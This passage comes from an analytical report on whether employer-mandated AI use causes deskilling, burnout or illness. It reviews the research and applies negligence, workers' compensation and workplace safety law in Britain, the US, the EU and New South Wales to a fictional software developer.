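Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured them without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is removed. Their result does not rule out a lasting loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

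### Learning with AI

Experiments that randomly assign who gets AI remove many of the doubts about the Polish study. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, Shen and Tamkin asked professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster. In a group of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help improved people's performance while they had it but worsened their later performance without it.

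Contractor and Reyes found the opposite among 211 participants. Access to AI raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later.

The way people use AI may explain much of this disagreement. Participants who asked for explanations or hints tended to do better later than those who asked for finished text or solutions. But they chose how to use it, and stronger learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations or hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, has the same limitation. Once the AI was gone, people who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but those who asked may have found the puzzles harder from the start.

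If this explanation is right, the form of an employer's requirement matters. A token quota rewards a junior engineer for asking AI to write code but gives the engineer no reason to ask how the code works. A tight deadline would also encourage the engineer to ask for code without asking how it works.

### Burnout and illness

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), the largest study of burnout and AI use, used Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees from 2023 to early 2026. Among people who said their employer had no clear AI strategy, frequent AI use was associated with burnout 0.115 standard deviations higher. The difference was about 0.04 where there was a clear strategy. Among people who changed jobs, it was 0.27 without a clear strategy and 0.04 with one.

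These effects are small, and the direction of causation is uncertain. An overworked employee may turn to AI to cope, and an employer without a clear AI strategy may be badly run in other ways. Makridis did find that a clear AI strategy was closely tied to trust and good feedback from managers. The surveys measured AI use, not whether the employer required it.

Evidence on mental fatigue is more limited. *AI and the New Frontier of Cognitive Safety*, an opinion piece in the safety magazine *Occupational Health & Safety*, calls the erosion of judgment "already measurable" and cites research in which 10 to 15 minutes of AI assistance reduced people's persistence. This finding is a reason to study longer use, but it cannot show how someone is affected after a year of using AI at work.

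The evidence for psychological illness is even weaker. Arvind Karunakaran, a Stanford researcher quoted in the Washington Post report, said employees whose employers mandate AI tend to feel devalued and disengaged in the medium to long term. Feeling devalued can be a harm, but it is not a psychiatric diagnosis. The trauma that content moderators report comes from disturbing material, so it provides little evidence about the effects of ordinary AI tools.

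### Four tests of the evidence

An epidemiologist would want a comparison group, a measure of each person's dose, a check on whether the effect lasts after exposure stops, and an account of exposure outside work. The main workplace studies include some of these.

| Study | Comparison group | Individual dose | Effect after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsan and colleagues | None | Not linked to skill loss | Informal exercise only |
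| Budzyń and colleagues | The same centres before AI | Not reported | Not tested |
| Pedersen and colleagues | The same doctors before AI | Periods with and without AI | No significant change |
| He and colleagues | Colleagues not using AI | Usage logs | Not tested |
| Makridis | Other employees, and the same people over time | Self-reported frequency | Not tested |

He and colleagues have the best measure of dose. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. With asbestos, a response that rose with dose helped establish the cause. The same pattern is weaker evidence here because developers chose their own dose, and productive developers may use AI more because they have more work.

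An employer's rule requiring AI use is a poor substitute for measuring how much workers actually use it. In the Omni Calculator survey, 26% of workers admitted to avoiding or refusing AI without telling their manager or team. The Amazon leaderboard shows that employees may also inflate their use.

Use outside work can make it hard to tell whether a job caused the harm. This is a minor problem for the hospital studies, because people don't draft radiation plans at home, but a serious one for general tools such as chatbots. If a copywriter's writing gets worse, the cause could be an employer's quota for AI use or a habit of asking a chatbot to write private messages. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that 76% of employed users with a subscription from their employer used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38% of those on free versions.

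None of these studies compared people who had to use AI with similar people who could decline. An employer could make that comparison by introducing a requirement in randomly chosen teams first, and testing how well everyone performs without AI before the requirement starts, while it is in force, and some months after it ends.

### The case for using AI

Many workers say AI helps them. In the CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll, 68% of users said it saved them time, 56% felt more confident in their skills and 45% said it improved their critical thinking. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, 42% said regular AI use saved them eight hours (Fortune, 2026). A participant in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of software developers, finished a 90-page document in two days instead of two weeks. But people are poor judges of their own skill, and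 workers do not always get to keep the time they save. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers do not share their bosses' view.

AI can also take over dull or harmful work, such as the first review of violent images. Requiring people to use a tool may also help them discover that it is useful. CUHK Business School describes a Chinese education company that temporarily required its sales staff to use an AI tool. The staff kept using it after the requirement ended.

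A deeper objection is that losing a skill is often worthwhile when a better tool replaces it. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* notes that the printing press displaced scribes and copyists. Few people would say that an office worker who cannot copy a manuscript by hand has been injured.

This objection can be strong, as it is for colonoscopy. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. The Polish study found a loss of 6 points when the AI was off. If both figures applied at one clinic, patients there would be better off overall if doctors used AI in more than 43% of examinations. The true gain may be smaller, because Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some doctors in those trials did worse without AI because they had grown used to it.

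Patients can benefit from a doctor's use of AI even if the doctor loses skill. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried similar software for three months, saw no significant improvement and did not keep it. A doctor who had come to depend on AI would be less useful there. Whether a lost skill matters to a worker depends on whether the next employer has the same tool and whether the skill returns with practice, which nobody has yet measured well.

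## How these rules apply to an employer that requires AI use

Ruth is a fictional software developer in England. She worked for three companies in turn, and each made her use AI coding tools: firm A for 36 months from January 2025, firm B for 24 months and firm C for 12, ending in December 2030. She also used a chatbot at home throughout those years. In October 2030 a doctor diagnosed her with depression. In February 2031 she failed a programming test that did not allow AI, although she had passed a similar one in 2024. She blames her employers for both the illness and the lost skill. All three firms are still trading and insured, so unlike Arthur Fairchild's widow, she has no trouble finding someone to sue. This example assumes that the law and the research stay as they were in late 2026.

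### The lost skill

This part of Ruth's claim probably fails at the first step, because a lost skill is unlikely to count as an injury. Her best precedent is *Dryden*, the platinum case. Ruth could compare a developer who cannot code unaided to Lady Black's coffee taster with a fading sense of taste. But the taster has lost part of a bodily sense, and a skin test could detect the platinum workers' antibody. Ruth has neither a diagnosis nor a bodily change that a doctor could identify. Forgetting presumably alters the brain in some way, but a court that called this an injury would also have to count forgetting school French as one. Without an injury, she probably cannot recover her lost earnings in negligence.

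The loss may also be temporary. If a few weeks of practice would restore her skill, a judge could dismiss the loss as negligible. If few employers in 2031 still want people to code unaided, the loss may not reduce her pay.

The time limit is harder to apply than it was for Henry Wilson's mesothelioma, because nobody diagnoses a lost skill. Suppose Ruth noticed in mid-2027 that she could no longer find bugs without the assistant. A court might decide that her three years to sue began then and ended in mid-2030, before she took the test. She could reply that the Limitation Act counts only knowledge of a significant injury, and that a few bad afternoons did not amount to that.

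On cause, the experiments that found people learning less with AI mostly involved new material, while Ruth was already experienced when she joined firm A. The evidence on experienced workers is weaker and mixed. She also has only two test results, six years apart, so nobody can tell when her skill declined. Depression might explain the second result, since it often impairs concentration and memory. But if depression reduced her ability to work, her lost earnings could form part of the damages for that illness, and she would not need to prove a separate injury.

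In most American states, the exclusive remedy rule would be another obstacle to a lawsuit. Workers' compensation covers injury and illness, so a worker who lost a skill without suffering either would probably receive no benefits. Ruth might argue, as William Herold's executor did about mesothelioma, that if the compensation statute doesn't cover a loss, it doesn't bar a lawsuit over it. Winning that argument would achieve little, because she would still have to show an injury that negligence law recognises.

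### The depressive illness

Ruth's diagnosis counts as an injury, and if the limitation period starts in October 2030, she has until October 2033 to sue. Her claim is more likely to fail on breach of duty or causation.

Under *Hatton*, the employer must have been able to foresee that this particular employee would become ill. Ruth seemed well at firms A and B and never complained, so her claims against them probably fail. She could not argue that published research should have alerted them, as an asbestos worker can after 1965, because no study has included diagnoses of workers whose employers required AI use. Her claim against firm C is stronger if she told her manager in June 2030 that checking AI-written code took up her evenings, that she had stopped sleeping and that she felt ill. If C only gave her the number of a counselling service, her case would be much like Tracy Daw's against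 Intel.

Ruth could claim either that AI made her ill or that overwork did. To prove that AI did, she would need evidence that required AI use causes depression. The largest study of AI use and burnout measured neither depression nor whether the employer required the AI, so a court could not take a relative risk from it. Psychiatrists are used to assessing whether overwork contributed to an illness, and one could testify that her workload had materially contributed to hers. Her best claim against C therefore has little to do with AI. The tools were the reason she had so much code to check, but C was at fault for leaving her to check it after she had said it was making her ill.

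C might ask to pay for only part of the illness. *Konczak* suggests that this would fail if Ruth had been under strain at A and B but not ill. A court could still reduce the damages to reflect the chance that she would have become depressed anyway.

If Ruth worked in California, she would have to seek workers' compensation and show that work contributed more to her illness than everything else in her life combined. In Florida she would generally get nothing. In a state that applies the last-injurious-exposure rule to illnesses like hers, C could owe the whole benefit even though she spent only 12 of the 72 months there. The exclusive remedy rule would not protect the company that made the AI, so she could sue that company. American typists who sued keyboard makers rarely won.

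### Dividing the harm by months

Suppose a court did find all three firms liable and had to divide the damages. Ruth used AI at work for 72 months, so A's share is 50%, B's is 33% and C's is 17%. On damages of £100,000, they would pay about £50,000, £33,000 and £17,000.

These shares assume that every month did the same amount of harm. To check that, a court would need to know the dose-response relationship, meaning how the effect changes with the amount of exposure. When judges divide damages for asbestosis by time, they at least know that more dust makes the scarring worse. Nobody knows whether more AI use does more harm. The table shows how much the shares could change if Ruth used AI for one hour each working day at A, three at B and six at C.

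| What the harm depends on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of use | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Total hours of use | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Only the hours beyond four a day | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Only the first year of use | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Months of use, if the effect of each month halves every year | 11% | 38% | 51% |

C's share could be anything from nothing to the whole. The arithmetic in every row is correct, but no research shows which row to use. If Ruth also used her chatbot at home for an hour each working day, that would account for 29% of her total hours, and the firms' shares by hours would fall to 14%, 29% and 29%.

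The *Fairchild* exception spares some claimants from proving which employer caused the disease, but Ruth's depression does not fit its preconditions.

| Precondition | Ruth's depression |
|---|---|
| The employer breached a duty to protect her from the hazard | Possible for C if she complained. Requiring AI use is not a breach in itself |
| The breach materially increased her risk of the disease | No study gives a figure for the increase |
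| She has developed the disease | Met |
| All the exposures involved the same agent, or agents that work in substantially the same way | Doubtful. A tool that completes lines of code and a stream of AI-written changes to check may affect people differently |
| Medical science cannot establish whose exposure caused the disease | Science has not established that any of the exposures could cause it |

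The last row describes the most serious obstacle. James Heneghan's family had to prove that asbestos caused his cancer before the exception could help them, and Ruth cannot prove that AI caused her depression. Her case is closer to that of the premature baby in *Wilsher*, whose eye disease had five possible causes, because a divorce or money trouble could also explain her depression. Her use of AI at home would not by itself exclude her from the exception, since Barker had caused some of his own exposure to asbestos. But even if a court extended the exception to her, each firm would pay only for its share of the risk, as in *Heneghan*, so the court would still have to choose a row from the first table.

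### Usage logs as exposure records

Ruth's exposure records could be far better than an asbestos worker's. In Elaine Johnstone's case, the experts had to work out what a sick mechanic meant by "one day a week". An AI service can log the time of every request, the model used, the amount of text and sometimes the text itself.

A log is still an imperfect measure of dose. A count of requests does not show whether Ruth asked for an explanation or had the AI write the code for her, a difference that may affect how much people learn. Some employees also inflate their use to meet a target, as some at Amazon did. A court would have to examine the requests themselves, which raises problems of privacy and commercial secrecy.

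The employer and the AI supplier usually hold the work logs, while the records of home use are in Ruth's private account. The firms would certainly ask for the home records, since those could reduce their shares. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union lets her request her personal data, but only if someone has kept it. The American rule that employers must keep exposure records for 30 years covers toxic substances and harmful physical agents, not AI logs. The EU's AI Act will require employers to keep the logs of certain "high-risk" systems for at least six months. Ruth left firm A almost three years before her diagnosis, so a log that A kept for only six months would be gone by then.

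*Keefe* is unlikely to help Ruth with missing logs if her employers had no duty to make or keep them. A rule could require employers to record each worker's monthly hours and number of requests, but let them delete the text of the messages. That would preserve a rough measure of dose without storing years of private messages.

### New South Wales's law on digital work systems

Safety regulators can act without an injured claimant, so they do not have to answer most of these questions. New South Wales has recently put more weight on prevention, with new laws that strengthen enforcement over psychosocial hazards while narrowing access to workers' compensation (Cueto, 2026, *Mental health reforms shift risk for NSW businesses*).

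The state was also the first in Australia to write AI expressly into its safety law. The Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". It makes two changes to the duties of anyone running a business, which NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) sets out:

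- Section 19 already requires a business to protect its workers' health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable. A new paragraph adds that this includes risks from the business's use of digital work systems.
- Section 21A deals with digital systems that allocate work. The business must consider whether the allocation creates excessive or unreasonable workloads, excessive or unreasonable performance metrics, excessive or unreasonable monitoring, or unlawful discrimination.

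Section 19 fits an employer like Ruth's better than section 21A does. A manager who tells developers to use a chatbot is not using the chatbot to allocate work, so section 21A might not apply. Section 21A would apply if an AI system decided which code each developer had to check that day and gave Ruth too much. Both sections protect health and safety, not employability, so neither clearly covers a lost skill unless the loss makes someone's work dangerous, as it would for a plant operator who can no longer take over when the automatic controls fail.

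A person running a business faces a maximum penalty of about A$2.3 million, ten years in prison, or both for the most serious breaches of safety duties, according to L&E Global (2026).

In New South Wales, union officials with a safety permit will be able to demand "reasonable assistance" to inspect a digital work system if they suspect a breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to A$66,770, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* notes that these officials could already inspect such systems, so the new right is to the employer's help. That help matters because officials can't see how an algorithm sets a worker's targets the way they can see that a machine is missing a guard.

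Most of the Act had not come into force by June 2026. It became law on 18 February, but SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* lists only the provisions for preparing guidelines on union inspections as having started. The regulator says the rest will start after it publishes the guidelines, but the law firm Holding Redlich thinks the Act lets the government bring the two main duties into force sooner. The state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election.

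The delay may matter less than it seems. According to Mallesons, many commentators thought section 19 already covered AI, and SafeWork NSW describes the new paragraph as a clarification. Allens' *Recent developments in work health and safety law* (2025) reports that the regulator has also responded to psychosocial risks in a white-collar workplace with a prohibition notice, an order it has traditionally used to stop physically dangerous work.

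### Guidance from safety agencies

Safe Work Australia, which drafts the model safety laws that most Australian states have adopted, tells businesses to treat AI like any other hazard by identifying what could go wrong, assessing and controlling the risk, and checking that the controls work, while consulting workers throughout. FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reported the guidance's release in July 2026.

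Several of its examples match Ruth's job at firm C. When software takes over routine tasks, the remaining work may be more demanding. People may spend more of their day reviewing AI output, have little control over their pace, or receive too little training. The agency suggests letting workers change the pace, switch tasks or take breaks. Businesses must also review their controls before a software update that could bring new risks. A supplier can change an AI tool overnight, so an assessment from January may be out of date by March, whereas an asbestos pipe stayed the same for decades.

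The examples do not include loss of skill. *You vs. the Robot Factory* (Sadowski, 2025) does include it, along with work that is too intense because people have to keep up with an algorithm. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) funded the article, but its conclusions are Sadowski's own. Sadowski argues that an algorithm cannot create a new physical hazard by itself, because it has no physical substance, and can only change the risk from something else, such as a forklift it steers. But Sadowski argues that it can create a psychosocial hazard directly, by changing how people work and what skills they need.

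*Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025) divides the precautions between the employer and the software's developer. The employer controls the design of the work, including training, deadlines and the number of people who check output, while the developer controls the design of the software, such as whether it explains its answers. An employer can change the work immediately but has to ask the developer to change the software.

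Neither the Australian guidance nor the American article specifies how many hours of AI use are too many. Sadowski says research in this field is "in its infancy", and he built his framework from an informal review of the literature and conversations with specialists. The framework is a useful list of what to look for, but it is not evidence that any particular amount of AI use causes harm.

### General duties in Britain, America and the European Union

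Britain has no equivalent of the New South Wales Act, but section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees' health, safety and welfare so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty extends to mental health, so an employer should include the workload from AI in the risk assessment that the 1999 regulations require. British employers must also consult staff or their safety representatives about how new technology will affect health and safety, including at the planning stage. HSE can enforce these duties before anyone falls ill. Ruth could not sue for a breach of section 2, but a missing risk assessment would be useful evidence in her negligence claim against firm C.

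American law protects her much less. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are "likely to cause death or serious physical harm". OSHA must also show that the employer had a feasible way to reduce the hazard. A lost skill is not physical harm, and OSHA would struggle to show that depression qualifies. It would also have to prove that required AI use is a recognised hazard, which current research hardly supports.

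The European Union's AI Act, amended in July 2026, includes two duties towards workers. Article 4 originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". It now requires them to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The definition includes awareness of AI's risks and of the "possible harm it can cause". *AI literacy*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the duty applies to ordinary chatbots and to organisations of any size. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone suffers harm.

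Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system on them. High-risk systems include those that decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on someone's behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. An assistant that helps Ruth write code is not normally high-risk, but an AI system that graded her on how well she used the assistant probably would be. The duties for these high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, a postponement that Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the most consequential of the July changes. Even then, Article 26(7) will not require the employer to tell workers what the system might do to their health.

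Older European law fills part of this gap. The union-aligned British safety magazine Hazards notes that the EU's framework directive on workplace safety requires employers to consult workers on "the planning and introduction of new technologies". Two researchers it quotes, Aude Cefaliello and Jan Popma, argue that this means consulting workers before buying the system, while workers can still influence the decision on whether it is needed.

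### What warnings and protection would look like

The duties to warn workers about asbestos and protect them from it have rough equivalents for AI. Some are already law in some jurisdictions, but others are only ideas.

| Measure | What it would mean for Ruth | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Known risks | A short statement of what research has and has not found | Legal duty in Britain for risks that the employer's assessment identifies. Partly a legal duty in the EU, through training under Article 4 |
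| Vendor warnings | The supplier tells C what it knows about effects on skill and workload | Arguable. Safe Work Australia says designers of AI have safety duties, but suppliers have no equivalent of the chemical data sheet |
| Workload limits | Targets that leave her a manageable amount of work | Legal duty in Britain and Australia to control the risk. Limits specific to AI are only proposed |
| Time to check output | C counts hours spent reviewing AI-written code as part of her job | Arguable, as a way to control workload |
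| Unaided practice | She completes one task a week without AI | Only proposed |
| A way to opt out | She can decline AI for a task without a penalty | Only proposed for most workers. Arguable for someone whose illness counts as a disability |

A short, truthful statement of the risks in 2026 could say that relying on AI may reduce how much people learn, that its effect on experienced workers is uncertain, and that no study has shown that required AI use causes illness. The worry in *Pickford* that a warning might bring on the condition applies much less here, because telling people they may lose a skill gives them a reason to practise it.

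Employers cannot write the whole statement themselves, because the supplier knows more about its product and can test it on many more people. An AI company could study how its product affects the people who use it, including their work without it, which the insulation makers in *Borel* had not done for their own product. It could then publish the results. Sadowski thinks buyers can push for this without waiting for regulation, because vendors respond to what their customers ask for.

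Checking time is the easiest measure to put into numbers. If a careful review takes 30 minutes and C asks Ruth to review 40 code changes a month instead of 20, she needs ten more hours a month. Unless C removes ten hours of her other work, she has to work late or skim. The reviewers whom He and colleagues studied seem to have skimmed.

The hierarchy of controls suggests that an employer should begin with measures near the top, such as removing a quota for AI use, which ends the pressure to hand work to the AI while leaving the tool available. Sadowski recommends asking whether a task needs the algorithm at all, since some businesses adopt one for its "cool factor". Redesigning the tool, for instance so that it offers a junior developer a hint before a full solution, is the equivalent of isolating the dust. Unaided practice belongs near the bottom with the respirator, because it works only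 if Ruth keeps doing it. She will be tempted to skip it whenever a deadline approaches, so C would have to schedule and protect time for it.

A right to opt out of AI is also of little use if workers are penalized for exercising it. Some companies block the promotion of staff who are reluctant to use AI, and few people there would opt out. An employer can more easily let someone opt out of using AI for a single task than opt out altogether, which some jobs may no longer allow.

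Australia may turn more of these measures into law. In February 2025, a parliamentary committee recommended a code of practice that would limit the use of AI at work to reduce psychosocial risks, Hazards reports. In October 2026, an official review of the model safety laws called for a national strategy covering work intensity and workers' loss of control, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement by the national union federation, the ACTU. In *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, the ACTU also welcomed a government plan for mandatory AI protections and a dedicated regulator. None of these proposals is in force.

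### What employers object to

Employers' first complaint is the cost. Business NSW's *Heavy-handed AI rules set to slug NSW business* (2026) said the state's bill would put a heavy new burden on hundreds of thousands of businesses and break with nationally consistent safety law. Some of the measures would be expensive. Two hours of unaided practice in a 40-hour week take up 5% of a developer's time, which costs £3,000 a year on a salary of £60,000. A company with 800 developers would spend £2.4 million a year. It can afford that if AI has greatly increased what they produce, and otherwise it has less reason to require AI.

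Business NSW also wanted only government inspectors to carry out inspections, because the systems hold sensitive information. That concern is fair for AI logs, which may contain customers' data and private messages. Parliament removed the word "software" from the definition to ease fears that unions could read company email. The guidelines could go further by limiting officials to totals and settings unless they need more.

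The law is also vague. Mallesons notes that the New South Wales Act does not define an "excessive or unreasonable" workload or metric, though it thinks existing codes of practice on fatigue and psychosocial hazards may help. Firm C cannot measure exposure and compare it with a legal limit, as a business that handles asbestos can by testing the air. A legislature could not sensibly set such a limit for Firm C, because nobody knows how the harm varies with the amount of exposure. Until someone does, a general duty is probably better than an arbitrary limit, but regulators should be slow to prosecute an employer whose reasonable assessment turned out to be wrong.

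Critics who say that section 19 already covered AI cannot easily argue that restating it imposes a heavy burden. Their objection to the inspection power and the paperwork for section 21A is stronger, because both are new.

The most serious of these objections is that the evidence is thin. Asbestos rules are based on evidence of thousands of deaths, and one can reasonably ask why a company should pay to prevent an illness that its tools have not been shown to cause. The "reasonably practicable" standard partly answers this, since it weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk. Weak evidence can justify cheap measures, such as dropping a quota or counting review time as work, but not a costly programme for every office. The evidence is also better for workload than for AI itself, because courts and regulators dealt with overwork long before chatbots existed.

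Employers are also in the best position to improve the evidence. Firm C could have given Ruth a one-hour coding test without AI when she joined and another when she left. Comparing the two results would have shown whether her skill had declined during that year, though not why.
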